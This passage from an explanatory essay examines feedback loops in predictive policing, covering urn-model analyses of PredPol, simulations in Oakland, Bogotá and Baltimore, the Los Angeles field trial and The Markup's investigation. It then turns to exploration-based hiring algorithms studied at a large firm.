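This loop entrenches the old gap but doesn't widen it on average, because the area with 62 percent of the records gets 62 percent of the visits and so produces 62 percent of the new records. An officer who instead chose an area at random each day would find equal amounts of crime in both, and the new records would gradually outweigh the old.

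### Ten percent against eleven

A slight difference in crime rates changes the result completely. Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. If the urn is evenly split, A gets 10 of every 21 new balls, or 47.6 percent. A's share of the urn falls a little, so it gets fewer visits and an even smaller share of the next balls.

The average drift in A's share is proportional to (λ_A − λ_B) × p(1 − p). This is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so A's share tends to fall toward zero. Ensign and colleagues apply a theorem about this kind of urn from Renlund's *Generalized Polya urns via stochastic approximation* (2010). It implies that B ends up with all the patrols from any starting counts that give each area at least one ball.

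This second loop exaggerates a real difference. One area's crime rate is one percentage point higher, which justifies sending it 52 percent of patrols, but the loop eventually sends it 100 percent. Correcting the old records would not change this result, whereas it would solve the problem if the crime rates were equal. Even if prejudiced policing had produced many records in the area with less crime, the loop would eventually withdraw every patrol from it.

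"Eventually" can mean an extremely long time, though. On the model's average path, the number of A balls grows in proportion to the number of B balls raised to the power 10/11. If each area starts with 500 balls, B doesn't have twice as many as A until the urn holds about 1.5 million. That takes about 40,000 years at one visit a day, and about 400 years even at 100 visits a day. Over any period that matters to a police department, patrols in two areas with nearly equal crime rates would develop as if the rates were equal, and the old records would largely determine where the patrols went.

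The drift is faster if the system discards old data. To imitate PredPol's limited window of data, Ensign and colleagues ran simulations in which each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing after each round. This leaves fewer balls in the urn, so each new one makes more difference. They used the drug-use estimates to set daily crime rates of 3.69 for the area with 609 incidents and 2.82 for the one with 379. The first area's share approached 100 percent within 1,000 days. The researchers report similar results when no balls disappear, although the drift must then slow down as the urn fills.

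Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. Ensign and colleagues assume that an area should get the same share of police as it has of crime. A department that only wanted its one officer to discover as many crimes as possible should always send the officer to B, where 100 visits uncover 11 crimes on average, compared with 10.5 if the visits are split equally between A and B. But it would then stop collecting data about A and could miss a later rise in crime there.

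### Adding crimes that residents report

Residents can report crimes in both areas every day, wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn and assume that the reports match the true crime rates. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the first Oakland area gains balls in proportion to 3.69(1 + p) and the second in proportion to 2.82(2 − p), where p is the first area's share of the balls.

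The first area's correct share is 3.69/(3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7 percent. But if it gets 56.7 percent of patrols, it produces 58.9 percent of new records, so its share rises. The process settles when each area's share of new records equals its existing share. If p is the first area's share, that condition simplifies to 0.87p² + 5.64p − 3.69 = 0, which gives p = 59.9 percent. This split is performatively stable, and the starting counts don't affect it.

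The same calculation gives the long-run share for other weights. The last column compares the first area with a randomly chosen one, which had 7 past incidents and a daily crime rate of 2.36.

| Weight on discovered incidents | First area's share of patrols, against the second area | First area's share of patrols, against the random area |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| 50% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
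| 75% | 65.7% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly conclude that reports reduce runaway feedback but cannot entirely remove it. With equal weights, the remaining error is only three to five percentage points, so the result for discovered incidents alone is a poor guide to a system that relies heavily on calls from the public.

A bigger worry is that reports may not match true crime. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using survey data from its 19 urban districts, where victims reported between 13 and 33 percent of crimes, depending on the district. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on reported crimes only and had it choose 50 hot spots a day. In Usaquén, the district with the lowest reporting rate, it selected about a fifth as many hot spots as a model with perfect information would have. In Kennedy, where victims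 reported 28 percent of crimes, it selected 26 percent too many. Adjusting for each district's reporting rate made the number of hot spots more accurate but often put them in the wrong places, because a district's overall rate doesn't show which squares within it had the most unreported crime.

The Bogotá simulation has no feedback because its patrols don't affect reporting. In reality, policing may raise or lower reporting. Isaac cites a study of large American cities in which having 10 percent more officers per head was associated with a 1.54 percent higher reporting rate for household thefts. He also cites research from Milwaukee, where minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude.

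### Discarding discoveries to correct the record

As a simple remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the data before they reach the model. The department keeps each incident discovered in A with a probability equal to B's share of patrols, and each incident discovered in B with a probability equal to A's share.

Suppose area A gets 90 percent of patrols and area B gets 10 percent, and officers discover a crime on 10 percent of patrols in either area. In 1,000 patrols, they find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The filter keeps a tenth of the crimes from A and nine-tenths of those from B, which leaves about 9 from each.

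In general, A gains a ball with probability p × λ_A × (1 − p), and B gains one with probability (1 − p) × λ_B × p. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates, regardless of how patrols are currently split. Over time, the urn approaches that ratio too.

The filter is a form of inverse weighting, which survey researchers use when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample. If a pollster is nine times as likely to interview people from one group, each answer from that group should count one-ninth as much. The filter discards incidents instead of giving them smaller weights, so it keeps only 18 of the 100 discoveries in the example. Weighting would use all 100, but the 10 from B would count so heavily that a few chance discoveries there could noticeably change the forecast.

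Reported incidents need no filter, because they arrive from both areas every day. Ensign and colleagues also give extra weight to reports from the area the officer didn't visit, but this seems unnecessary, because if the department filters only the discoveries, both areas' expected additions are still in proportion to their true crime rates.

In the simulations, the filtered urns settled around the correct shares of 56.7 and 61.0 percent. Ensign and colleagues then tested the filter on PredPol's algorithm, retraining it every day on the previous 180 days of data. They ran each year-long simulation 300 times. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the correct shares, even when the data included reports. The urn result, in which the area with more crime always comes to dominate, is therefore only a rough guide to PredPol. With the filter, the forecasts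 were still noisy but centered on the correct shares.

The remedy works only if every area has some chance of being patrolled. In these simulations, the department chose an area at random, with probabilities based on PredPol's forecasts. But Ensign and colleagues describe PredPol's normal use as sending officers to the areas with the highest forecasts. If an area is never among them, officers make no discoveries there for the remedy to keep, so a real department would have to add some random patrols.

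The filter also assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go. Suppose crime is equal in A and B, but officers search twice as many people in A and find twice as much. The filter corrects for the number of patrols but not for what officers do on them, so A's share of the records would settle at 67 percent. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if recorded crime doesn't track true crime. This limitation is serious because unequal enforcement was the original reason for concern about Oakland's records.

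### Three forecasting methods in Baltimore

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, examined whether PredPol is worse than the simpler methods police might otherwise use. They simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore with real crime records from 2019 and compared PredPol with two versions of hot-spot mapping. This older method spreads the weight of each past crime over the surrounding area and sends patrols where the total is highest. One version used a month of data and the other at least a year.

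Semsar and colleagues tested each method in eight settings. They varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the type of crime (all recorded crimes or only aggravated assaults) and whether the system learned from residents' reports as well as from patrols. Each officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers had a 75 percent chance between them. In the settings that included residents' reports, residents reported 40 percent of crimes.

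PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by share of police, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. But its patrols became less evenly distributed across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer-term map. By the last day, the longer-term map was detecting the most crime in six settings.

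Like the Oakland studies, these results show that patrols can become more concentrated when a system learns from its own discoveries. They also show this problem in hot-spot mapping, so replacing PredPol with an older method would not necessarily remove it. The slower change with the longer-term map also fits the urn model, in which new records have less influence when there are more old ones.

The racial pattern differed from Oakland's. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it learned from aggravated assaults, but when it learned from all recorded crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations, so a shift towards white neighbourhoods could narrow the gap for a while. Semsar and colleagues suspect that the gap would later widen in the other direction, but they did not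 run the simulation long enough to find out. The trends also changed as crime moved around the city, whereas in the urn model crime rates stay constant and the drift always favours the same area.

This does not refute Lum and Isaac's findings about drug crime. The Baltimore data covered Part 1 crimes, the American police category for serious violent and property offences, which excludes drug possession. Semsar and colleagues also treated the police records as a complete list of crimes, whereas Lum and Isaac compared police records with an outside estimate. If Baltimore's police had missed more crime in some neighbourhoods than in others, patrols that repeated the error would have counted as accurate in the simulation.

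The Baltimore study also doesn't report a baseline run, where the forecasts use the same crimes but patrols don't affect the data. Lum and Isaac had one. Without it, it is hard to tell how much of the growing inequality came from the feedback loop and how much from changes in where crime occurred during those 300 days.

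## Los Angeles: a randomised trial and the record of deployed policing systems

In simulations, researchers' assumptions determine how much crime patrols find. Real officers may deter crime, ignore the forecasts or make arrests that never enter the model's data. The best field evidence comes from Los Angeles, where police tested PredPol's algorithm in a randomised trial between November 2011 and January 2013. Mohler and colleagues first reported the algorithm's effect on crime. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler then used the same trial to study arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). Brantingham and Mohler had a stake in the findings because they were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

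### The algorithm's map against an analyst's

The trial covered the Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest police divisions. Each day, the algorithm and a human analyst separately chose 20 boxes, 500 feet on a side, where they predicted burglary, car theft or theft from cars. A random draw decided which map the officers received. The officers did not know that the maps came from two sources, and were told to patrol the boxes whenever they had time to spare.

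Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests of Black, Latino and white people on the two kinds of day. The racial mix did not differ detectably, either overall (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). If the maps had the same effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the overall difference 70 percent of the time. Total arrests in each division did not rise on the algorithm's days, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled in all three divisions, so the algorithm's map changed where arrests happened.

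The researchers attribute the doubling to the algorithm's accuracy, because its boxes also contained more reported crime. When they divided arrests by crimes, the difference disappeared in two divisions and reversed in Foothill.

| Division | Days with analyst's map | Days with algorithm's map | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
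| Foothill | 62 | 62 | 14.9 | 8.5 | 0.009 |
| North Hollywood | 82 | 70 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 0.34 |
| Southwest | 117 | 117 | 10.3 | 10.7 | 0.75 |

These ratios are some evidence against the kind of discovery that drives the Oakland simulation. Suppose officers make 10 arrests per 100 recorded crimes in the analyst's boxes, and twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes only because they discover 10 more offences there. The ratio would then rise from 10 percent to at least 18 percent, because there would be 20 arrests and at most 110 recorded crimes. In the trial the ratio stayed level or fell, so recorded crime must have risen by about the same proportion as arrests. That fits the researchers' explanation, unless officers also recorded many offences without arresting anyone.

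### Why the trial could miss a feedback loop

Randomising by day is a good way to measure a map's effect on the day officers use it, but not to detect a feedback loop that builds up over months. Crimes recorded on both kinds of day went into the same records, which both the algorithm and the analyst could use for their next maps.

Suppose patrols on the algorithm's days uncover extra crime in one neighbourhood. Those crimes go into the division's database, and over six months both maps shift towards that neighbourhood, whose share of arrests rises from 30 to 40 percent on both kinds of day. The average would be 35 percent under both methods, so the trial would show no difference. To detect this loop, the police would have had to assign each division to one method for a long period and keep the divisions' records separate, and three divisions are too few for that.

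The trial also compared the algorithm's hot-spot map with another hot-spot map, made by analysts. If the analysts were already sending officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods more often than crime justified, an algorithm that did the same would show no added bias in this comparison. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased on days when officers used either map.

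Arrests are a narrow measure, too. According to the paper, the Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public in a typical year, of which 1.6 percent are arrests. The algorithm could have led to many more stops and searches without changing the number of arrests. The researchers consider this improbable, because the arrest rate per stop would have had to fall by just enough to offset the increase, but they had no data on stops.

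### Isaac's analysis of the same divisions

Isaac, who co-wrote the Oakland study, challenged the trial's conclusion in his dissertation, arguing in part that the arrests had little to do with the crimes being forecast. In Foothill, about 41 percent of arrests were for minor offences such as loitering and drug possession, and only 10.7 percent were for property crime. This weakens the trial as a test of the forecasts' accuracy. It also weakens the case for a feedback loop, because an arrest for loitering adds nothing to a record of burglaries and car thefts.

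He also recalculated arrests inside the boxes per 100,000 residents of each group. On days when the algorithm was used, the rate for Black residents tripled in Foothill and rose by 122 percent in Southwest. His test of the racial difference gave p = 0.001, whereas the original analysis had found no significant difference.

The new p-value is probably an artefact, because Isaac appears to have run the test on arrests per 100,000 people as if they were counts of arrests. Dividing by population cannot change the percentage increase from one kind of day to the other, which is 122 percent in the raw counts too, but it can make small numbers look large. Black residents were only 3.4 percent of Foothill's population. In a group of 5,000 people, one arrest becomes 20 per 100,000, and a test that treats those 20 as separate arrests will greatly overstate the evidence.

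His before-and-after analysis covers a longer period, which makes it more relevant to feedback. He divided small census areas in each division into four groups by how much crime police had recorded there before PredPol arrived. He then compared average monthly arrest rates before and after, adjusting for the seasons. Arrest rates in the quarter of areas with the most recorded crime changed as follows.

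| Division | Black residents | Latino residents | White residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | +47.5% | +25% | +48.4% |
| Southwest | +38% | +45% | fell |
| North Hollywood | +55.5% | +44.1% | +36.9% |

In Foothill and North Hollywood, Black arrest rates rose sharply only in this quarter. In Southwest, Black and Latino arrest rates rose by at least 20 percent in every quarter. Isaac concludes that PredPol seems to have amplified the department's existing habit of making many arrests in high-crime areas.

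The figures are consistent with that but can't establish it, because he did not compare these divisions with others in Los Angeles that weren't using PredPol. If the whole department was making more arrests in high-crime areas, the same pattern would have appeared without the software. The numbers also contain an error. The dissertation gives identical Black arrest rates for Foothill and North Hollywood, rising from 427 to 644 a month per 100,000 residents, but that is a 51 percent increase, which matches neither division's entry.

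### Crimes that victims report

Brantingham and colleagues have a more general reason to doubt that the Oakland result applies to systems like theirs. Most place-based systems forecast crimes such as burglary, robbery and assault, which the police mainly hear about from the public. They argue that if a loop does arise, it will pull patrols towards places where residents are calling for help. The designers of the Pittsburgh trial reported in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) likewise chose offences whose reporting was less likely to depend on police presence.

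The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much of the recorded crime police discover themselves. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that victims and witnesses account for around 80 percent of reported crimes and police on the scene for about 6 percent. If police discoveries made up 6 percent of new records in the urn model of Ensign and colleagues, the loop would hardly matter, because the busier Oakland area would settle at 57.1 percent of patrols, close to its correct share of 56.7 percent.

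That calculation assumes residents of both areas report the same fraction of crimes, and they may not. In the Bogotá simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, a grid square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it. A much simpler forecasting method produced similar disparities, so the problem lies in the data. Reporting also depends on the offence. In an American victim survey cited by Akpinar and colleagues, victims reported 63 percent of robberies but only 38 percent of simple assaults and 25 percent of rapes and sexual assaults.

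Police also decide which reports to record. The 2024 paper on under-reporting describes research in Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed areas were less willing to complain.

Evidence conflicts on whether forecasts based on victims' reports neglect minority neighbourhoods. Isaac cites a study of American survey data from 1973 to 2005 in which non-white victims were much less likely to go to the police. A 2012 government report found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to do so than white and richer ones. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial combinations. The direction of the error may therefore vary by city or offence.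 *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes looking for areas whose records differ from those of otherwise similar areas, but warns that such a difference does not measure how much crime is missing from the records.

Unequal reporting can entrench a difference between districts without a feedback loop. If one district reports 13 percent of its crimes and another reports 33 percent, each new batch of data has the same distortion, so retraining will never remove it. A loop arises only if policing changes how much people report, as it may have done in Milwaukee. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) mentions a New York study in which residents made fewer calls to the city's non-emergency line where police used more force. If they also reported fewer crimes, the software would predict less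 crime in those neighbourhoods, and the police might wrongly conclude that they were safe.

A department could adjust for reporting rates if it knew them, but its officers might not accept the result. In *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) tested 182 captains of Colombia's national police, the rank that usually assigns patrols. The captains saw the number of reports from two invented neighbourhoods, could look up the share of crimes that residents reported, and earned money for correctly identifying which neighbourhood had more crime. The one with fewer reports could have more crime, since 120 reports at a 75 percent reporting rate imply 160 crimes, while 100 reports at 50 percent imply 200.

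The captains were right 77 percent of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41 percent of the time when it had less. More than a third never looked at the reporting rates, though doing so carried no penalty. In one version of the task, choosing a city raised its reporting rate in the next round, as a patrol might, and one city began with a higher rate. In that version, 37 percent of captains locked themselves into overpredicting crime in the city with the higher rate. An algorithm that corrected for reporting rates did not improve the captains' average accuracy, because those who ignored the rates also overrode the algorithm. The study measured a feedback loop, but in a laboratory task where the researchers had written the rule linking patrols to reports.

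### 5.9 million forecasts

PredPol's recommendations outside trials were largely secret until 2021, when Gizmodo and The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, published an analysis of 5.9 million of the company's forecasts. PredPol had made the forecasts for 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021, and Gizmodo had found them on an unsecured server.

Reporters compared the forecasts with census data for areas of 600 to 3,000 people. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted 5 percent of areas had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the least-targeted areas had a larger share of white residents. In 27, the most-targeted areas had a larger share of low-income households. The overall relationship between forecasts and race was weak, however. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median correlation between an area's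 number of forecasts and its share of Black residents was 0.16, and for white residents it was −0.26.

The data also show that PredPol's software made nearly 9,600 forecasts of drug offences in Piscataway, New Jersey, although the company has denied that it predicts drug crime. When The Markup raised such cases, PredPol said that police departments make their own decisions about how to use the software.

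Singal, in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*, doubted that the investigation showed much. This doubt has some merit on the question of bias. An algorithm that predicted crime perfectly would also send more patrols to poor neighbourhoods if they had more crime, and the analysis had no independent measure of crime like the drug-use survey in Oakland. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that areas got more forecasts because their residents reported crimes at a higher rate. That may well be true, but it does not show whether those areas had more crime or only more reporting.

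In a 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders, researchers calculated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. They also found a way to reduce this disparity, though it made the algorithm somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, saying that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

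The investigation provides even less evidence about feedback than about bias, because it added up each area's forecasts over the whole period and so could not show whether they became more concentrated with each round. In the 11 places that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime there that day. Either the forecasts were not changing what officers did, or the records were too crude to show a change.

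### Software that nobody followed

In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers seem to have ignored the forecasts almost completely. Between February and December 2018, PredPol made 23,760 forecasts for the city, and officers visited the boxes in question 129 times. The police told reporters that they had never used the software to direct patrols and that the visits were coincidences. (The company's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. The department could not explain this.)

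Because patrols had not affected the results, The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) could check the remaining 23,631 forecasts against later crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime's type, place and shift, a success rate below 0.5 percent. The rate was 0.6 percent for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1 percent for burglary.

These rates make the software look worse than it was. Residents and police reported only 336 crimes of the relevant types in that period, so even if each had matched a different forecast, the success rate would have been about 1.4 percent. A more informative measure is the share of crimes that PredPol anticipated, which was 34 out of 336, or 10 percent. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

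The 129 visits matter more for feedback loops than the forecasts' accuracy, because a forecast that officers don't follow cannot affect the next round of data, however biased it is. Plainfield was not the only department to show little interest. The Los Angeles police's inspector general found that officers there spent less than a minute at most forecast locations, though more than an hour at a few. None of the other 37 departments could point The Markup to an arrest that came directly from a forecast.

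### What became of PredPol

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors to police departments, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a patrol-planning product called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said it had not bought the crime-prediction code, but it had owned HunchLab, a rival forecasting system, since 2018. By the time Geolitica closed, it was selling cheaper packages without forecasts, and the police in San Ramon, California, had chosen one.

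Isaac cites a 2016 survey in which more than 30 of the 50 largest American police forces had deployed predictive policing or were exploring it. No comparable recent count seems to exist, so it is hard to say how many departments forecast crime by place in 2026. The practice still has defenders. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) describes it as a natural extension of hot-spot policing when departments use it openly and carefully, but calls the results of place-based forecasting mixed. The method has therefore outlasted PredPol, though forecasts may now be harder to spot inside broader patrol software.

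Some current systems choose people instead of places. According to a September 2026 item on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, 404 Media reported that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass names to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Such a system could also learn from its own choices, since a search produces evidence only about the people officers stop.

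### Has anyone measured a runaway loop?

No published study appears to have measured a runaway loop in a deployed policing system. To measure one, researchers would have to track what the model forecast, where officers then went, what new records their presence produced, and how those records changed later forecasts. They would also need a comparison to show what the forecasts would have been otherwise. The Los Angeles trial covered an early part of this cycle, finding that the algorithm's map doubled arrests inside the boxes. But nobody has traced those arrests into later forecasts, and most of them were probably for offences that PredPol wasn't predicting.

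Hardly anyone has had the data to look for a loop, so the absence of a measured one is only weak evidence that loops are rare. The Markup made more than 100 public-records requests to 43 agencies, and only two supplied any record of officers' visits to the boxes. Portage, in Michigan, sent records for two days out of almost three years. Plainfield also sent records, but its crime reports did not indicate whether an officer or a member of the public had reported each incident. Without that detail, researchers cannot separate the crimes that patrols discovered from those the police would have learned of anyway. Even the Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues left out any effect of patrols on the crime rate.

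A department that records who reported each crime could test fairly cheaply whether its patrols' discoveries are making its model's predictions more concentrated. Each night it would retrain two copies of the model, one on all the records and one without the crimes that officers discovered in the boxes the model had sent them to. Officers would follow only the first copy's map. If that map became steadily more concentrated than the second copy's, the patrols' discoveries would be the cause. The test would not detect any change in residents' willingness to call the police, since their reports go into both copies.

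## Choosing whom to interview at one large firm

Unlike police departments, which have no list of the crimes they missed, employers have a list of the applicants they turned down. Researchers can use a firm's files to see each applicant's education and work history, and often their race and gender. But the firm doesn't know whether it would have hired the rejected applicants if it had interviewed them, so the selective labels problem arises here too.

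*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compares a Fortune 500 company's recruiters with two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. One algorithm picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, and the other also gives extra credit to unfamiliar kinds of applicant. The company never used either algorithm. The researchers simulated the algorithms' choices and retraining using the company's real records of applications, interviews and hires.

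### The company's records

The data cover 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in areas such as financial analysis and data science. Recruiters read the applications and rejected about 95 percent of them without meeting the applicants. The company hired only about a tenth of the people it interviewed, and the interviews took skilled employees away from their other work. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants but less than 5 percent of hires.

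Li and colleagues trained their first algorithm on the 2,617 applicants from 2016 and 2017 whom the company interviewed. It is an ordinary supervised model, which learns from past cases with known outcomes, and it estimates the probability that an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. Its accuracy is modest. Given one interviewee the company hired and one it did not, the model ranks the hired one higher 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

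The researchers then ran the model on the 39,947 people who applied from 2018 onwards, in rounds of 100. It selected as many people as the recruiters had, about six in every 100. After each round, the researchers added outcomes to the training data only for the people the model had selected, then retrained it.

When training a model, some firms treat every applicant they didn't interview as someone they wouldn't have hired. This common shortcut would create a much stronger feedback loop, because every applicant the model rejected would enter the next round of training as a failure. Li and colleagues avoid this shortcut. They also note that firms commonly train a model once and never update it.

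Even with correct outcome data, retraining can't fix a model's mistake about people it never selects. Li, Raymond and Bergman's 2021 draft of *Hiring as Exploration* illustrates this with a firm that would hire 20 percent of interviewees from group A and 40 percent from group B. An interview is worth its cost only if the chance of a hire is above 30 percent, so the firm should interview only people from B. But the firm has records of just three people. It hired one of the two from A and rejected the one from B.

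The model therefore estimates a hire rate of 50 percent for A and zero for B, and the firm interviews only people from A. The estimate for A then falls towards 20 percent, and once it is below 30 percent, the firm stops interviewing people from A as well. The estimate for B is still zero because one early candidate from B was unsuccessful, so if the firm follows the rule strictly, it ends up interviewing nobody.

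### A bonus for uncertainty

Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler can keep playing the machine that has paid best so far or try another one to learn how well it pays. A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which ranks options by an optimistic estimate of their value instead of the best single estimate. Li and colleagues use this version:

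score = p(x) + α √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is a list of numbers describing the applicant, p(x) is the predicted probability of a hire, and x̄ is the average of x in the training data. V is the sum of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ over everyone in the training data, and measures how much they differ from that average. The second term is the exploration bonus, which is large for applicants who are unusual in ways that few people in the data are. The constant α is the weight on the bonus. Li and colleagues set it to 1.96, the number used for 95 percent confidence intervals. If α were zero, the rule would be the same as the supervised model's.

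The calculation is short with a single characteristic. Suppose a firm has interviewed 1,000 people, 950 from a familiar group (x = 0) and 50 from a rare one (x = 1). It hired 285 (30 percent) from the familiar group and 10 (20 percent) from the rare group. The average x̄ is 0.05, and V is 950 × 0.05² + 50 × 0.95², or 47.5. Two new applicants, one from each group, would score as follows.

| | Familiar group | Rare group |
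|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a hire | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Distance from the average | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bonus (1.96 × distance ÷ √47.5) | 0.014 | 0.270 |
| Score | 0.314 | 0.470 |

The supervised model would choose the familiar applicant, and UCB would choose the rare one. If the firm kept hiring 20 percent of the rare-group applicants it interviewed, UCB would select about 150 more of them before the bonus shrank enough for familiar applicants to score higher. The firm would make about 15 fewer hires as a result of those interviews.

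But perhaps the first 50 were unlucky, or recruiters had chosen them badly, and the true rate for the rare group is 40 percent. UCB's estimate would rise toward that rate, and the firm would then gain about 10 hires for every 100 interviews. The supervised model's estimate would stay at 20 percent.

How much the formula explores is partly a choice. The bonus in this example is 27 percentage points, while the usual 95 percent margin of error for 10 hires out of 50 is about 11 points. The formula therefore explores more than its statistical name suggests. A smaller α would give rare applicants less of an advantage.

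In the real data, the bonus depends on all of an applicant's recorded characteristics, and in the 2021 draft, work history explained more of the variation in bonuses than race or gender did. In *Exploration-based algorithms can improve hiring quality and diversity*, Eastwood quotes Li's explanation that the algorithm explores Black and Hispanic candidates more because they are rarer, not because it is looking for them.

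An earlier paper, *Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019), had simulated a bandit method for hiring on data from a graduate programme in computer science. The method decides which applicants to examine more closely, through a phone interview or a visit, before the final selection. It explores to learn about the current applicants, whereas UCB explores partly to make better choices among future ones.

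### Who would have got an interview

The two algorithms made very different choices from the same applicants.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Women's share of interviewees | Hire rate among those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| UCB | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

The company held 2,275 interviews in this period, so these shares amount to about 214 Black or Hispanic interviewees under the recruiters, 96 under the supervised model and 553 under UCB. Black or Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants; their share of interviews was less than a third of that under the supervised model and nearly twice that under UCB.

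The supervised model selected more women than the recruiters had, even though about two-thirds of past applicants were men. It therefore did not simply favour the groups that were most common in the old records.

Li and colleagues conclude that a firm need not choose between diversity and quality. If the estimates are right, that is true for a firm that replaces its recruiters' choices with UCB's. A firm choosing between the two algorithms may still face a trade-off, because UCB's estimated hire rate is five percentage points lower.

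### Outcomes for people nobody interviewed

The racial shares are easy to calculate because the records include most applicants' race. The hire rates are harder to calculate because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms selected. Li and colleagues address this problem in three ways.

One way to compare the models is to consider only the people whom recruiters interviewed. The researchers trained another model to imitate the recruiters and had each model pick the better half of the interviewees. The company hired 17 percent of the people picked only by the supervised model, compared with 7 percent of those picked only by the imitation model. UCB did about as well as the supervised model. This comparison uses only real outcomes, but it assumes that results among interviewees carry over to everyone else. If recruiters are mainly good at weeding out hopeless applicants,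 the comparison would not measure that skill.

The figures of 32 and 27 percent come from reweighting, like the inverse weighting for police patrols. Among interviewees whom an algorithm would also have selected, the method gives more weight to those from backgrounds that recruiters rarely chose. It assumes that interviewed and rejected applicants with the same recorded characteristics would have done equally well. It also works only if recruiters interviewed at least some people of every kind that the algorithm selects.

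The first of these assumptions is plausible here, since recruiters never met the applicants and usually didn't see a cover letter. But they saw some details the model lacked, such as the name of an applicant's university, when the model had only its rank.

The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which let the researchers test whether recruiters made good use of such details. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50 percent more applicants than one at the 25th. Yet the company hired strict recruiters' interviewees no more often than lenient recruiters' interviewees. If recruiters could spot promise that the data missed, the strict ones should have had better results, because they passed only their top choices. This finding supports the reweighting, although it can't rule out hidden differences between particular kinds of applicant.

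The third estimate also relies on random assignment. It covers borderline applicants, whom a lenient recruiter would interview and a strict one would not. The company hired 8.5 percent of those with above-median UCB scores and 6.3 percent of those with lower scores. For the supervised model, the figures were 8.5 and 5.6 percent. This method doesn't require the recorded characteristics to capture everything that matters, but it assumes that recruiters affect who is hired only by choosing whom to interview, and that a lenient recruiter would interview anyone a strict one would.

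Judging by the paper's standard errors, each of these last differences is about as large as its margin of uncertainty, so chance could easily explain them. The supervised model's result on race is much clearer. Black and Hispanic people made up 4.5 percent of the borderline applicants it scored highly and 13.9 percent of those it scored poorly. For UCB, the shares were 9.8 and 6.9 percent, a difference that could also be due to chance.

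Most of the evidence that the algorithms choose better than recruiters therefore comes from the first two methods, and the exact hire rates depend on the reweighting alone. It is much more certain that the supervised model would interview fewer Black and Hispanic people.

### Hiding race and gender, or setting quotas

US law restricts treating applicants differently because of race or gender, and both algorithms used this information. When Li and colleagues removed it from UCB, the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24 to 14 percent, which was close to their share of applicants and still above their share of the interviewees recruiters chose. The estimated hire rate fell slightly.

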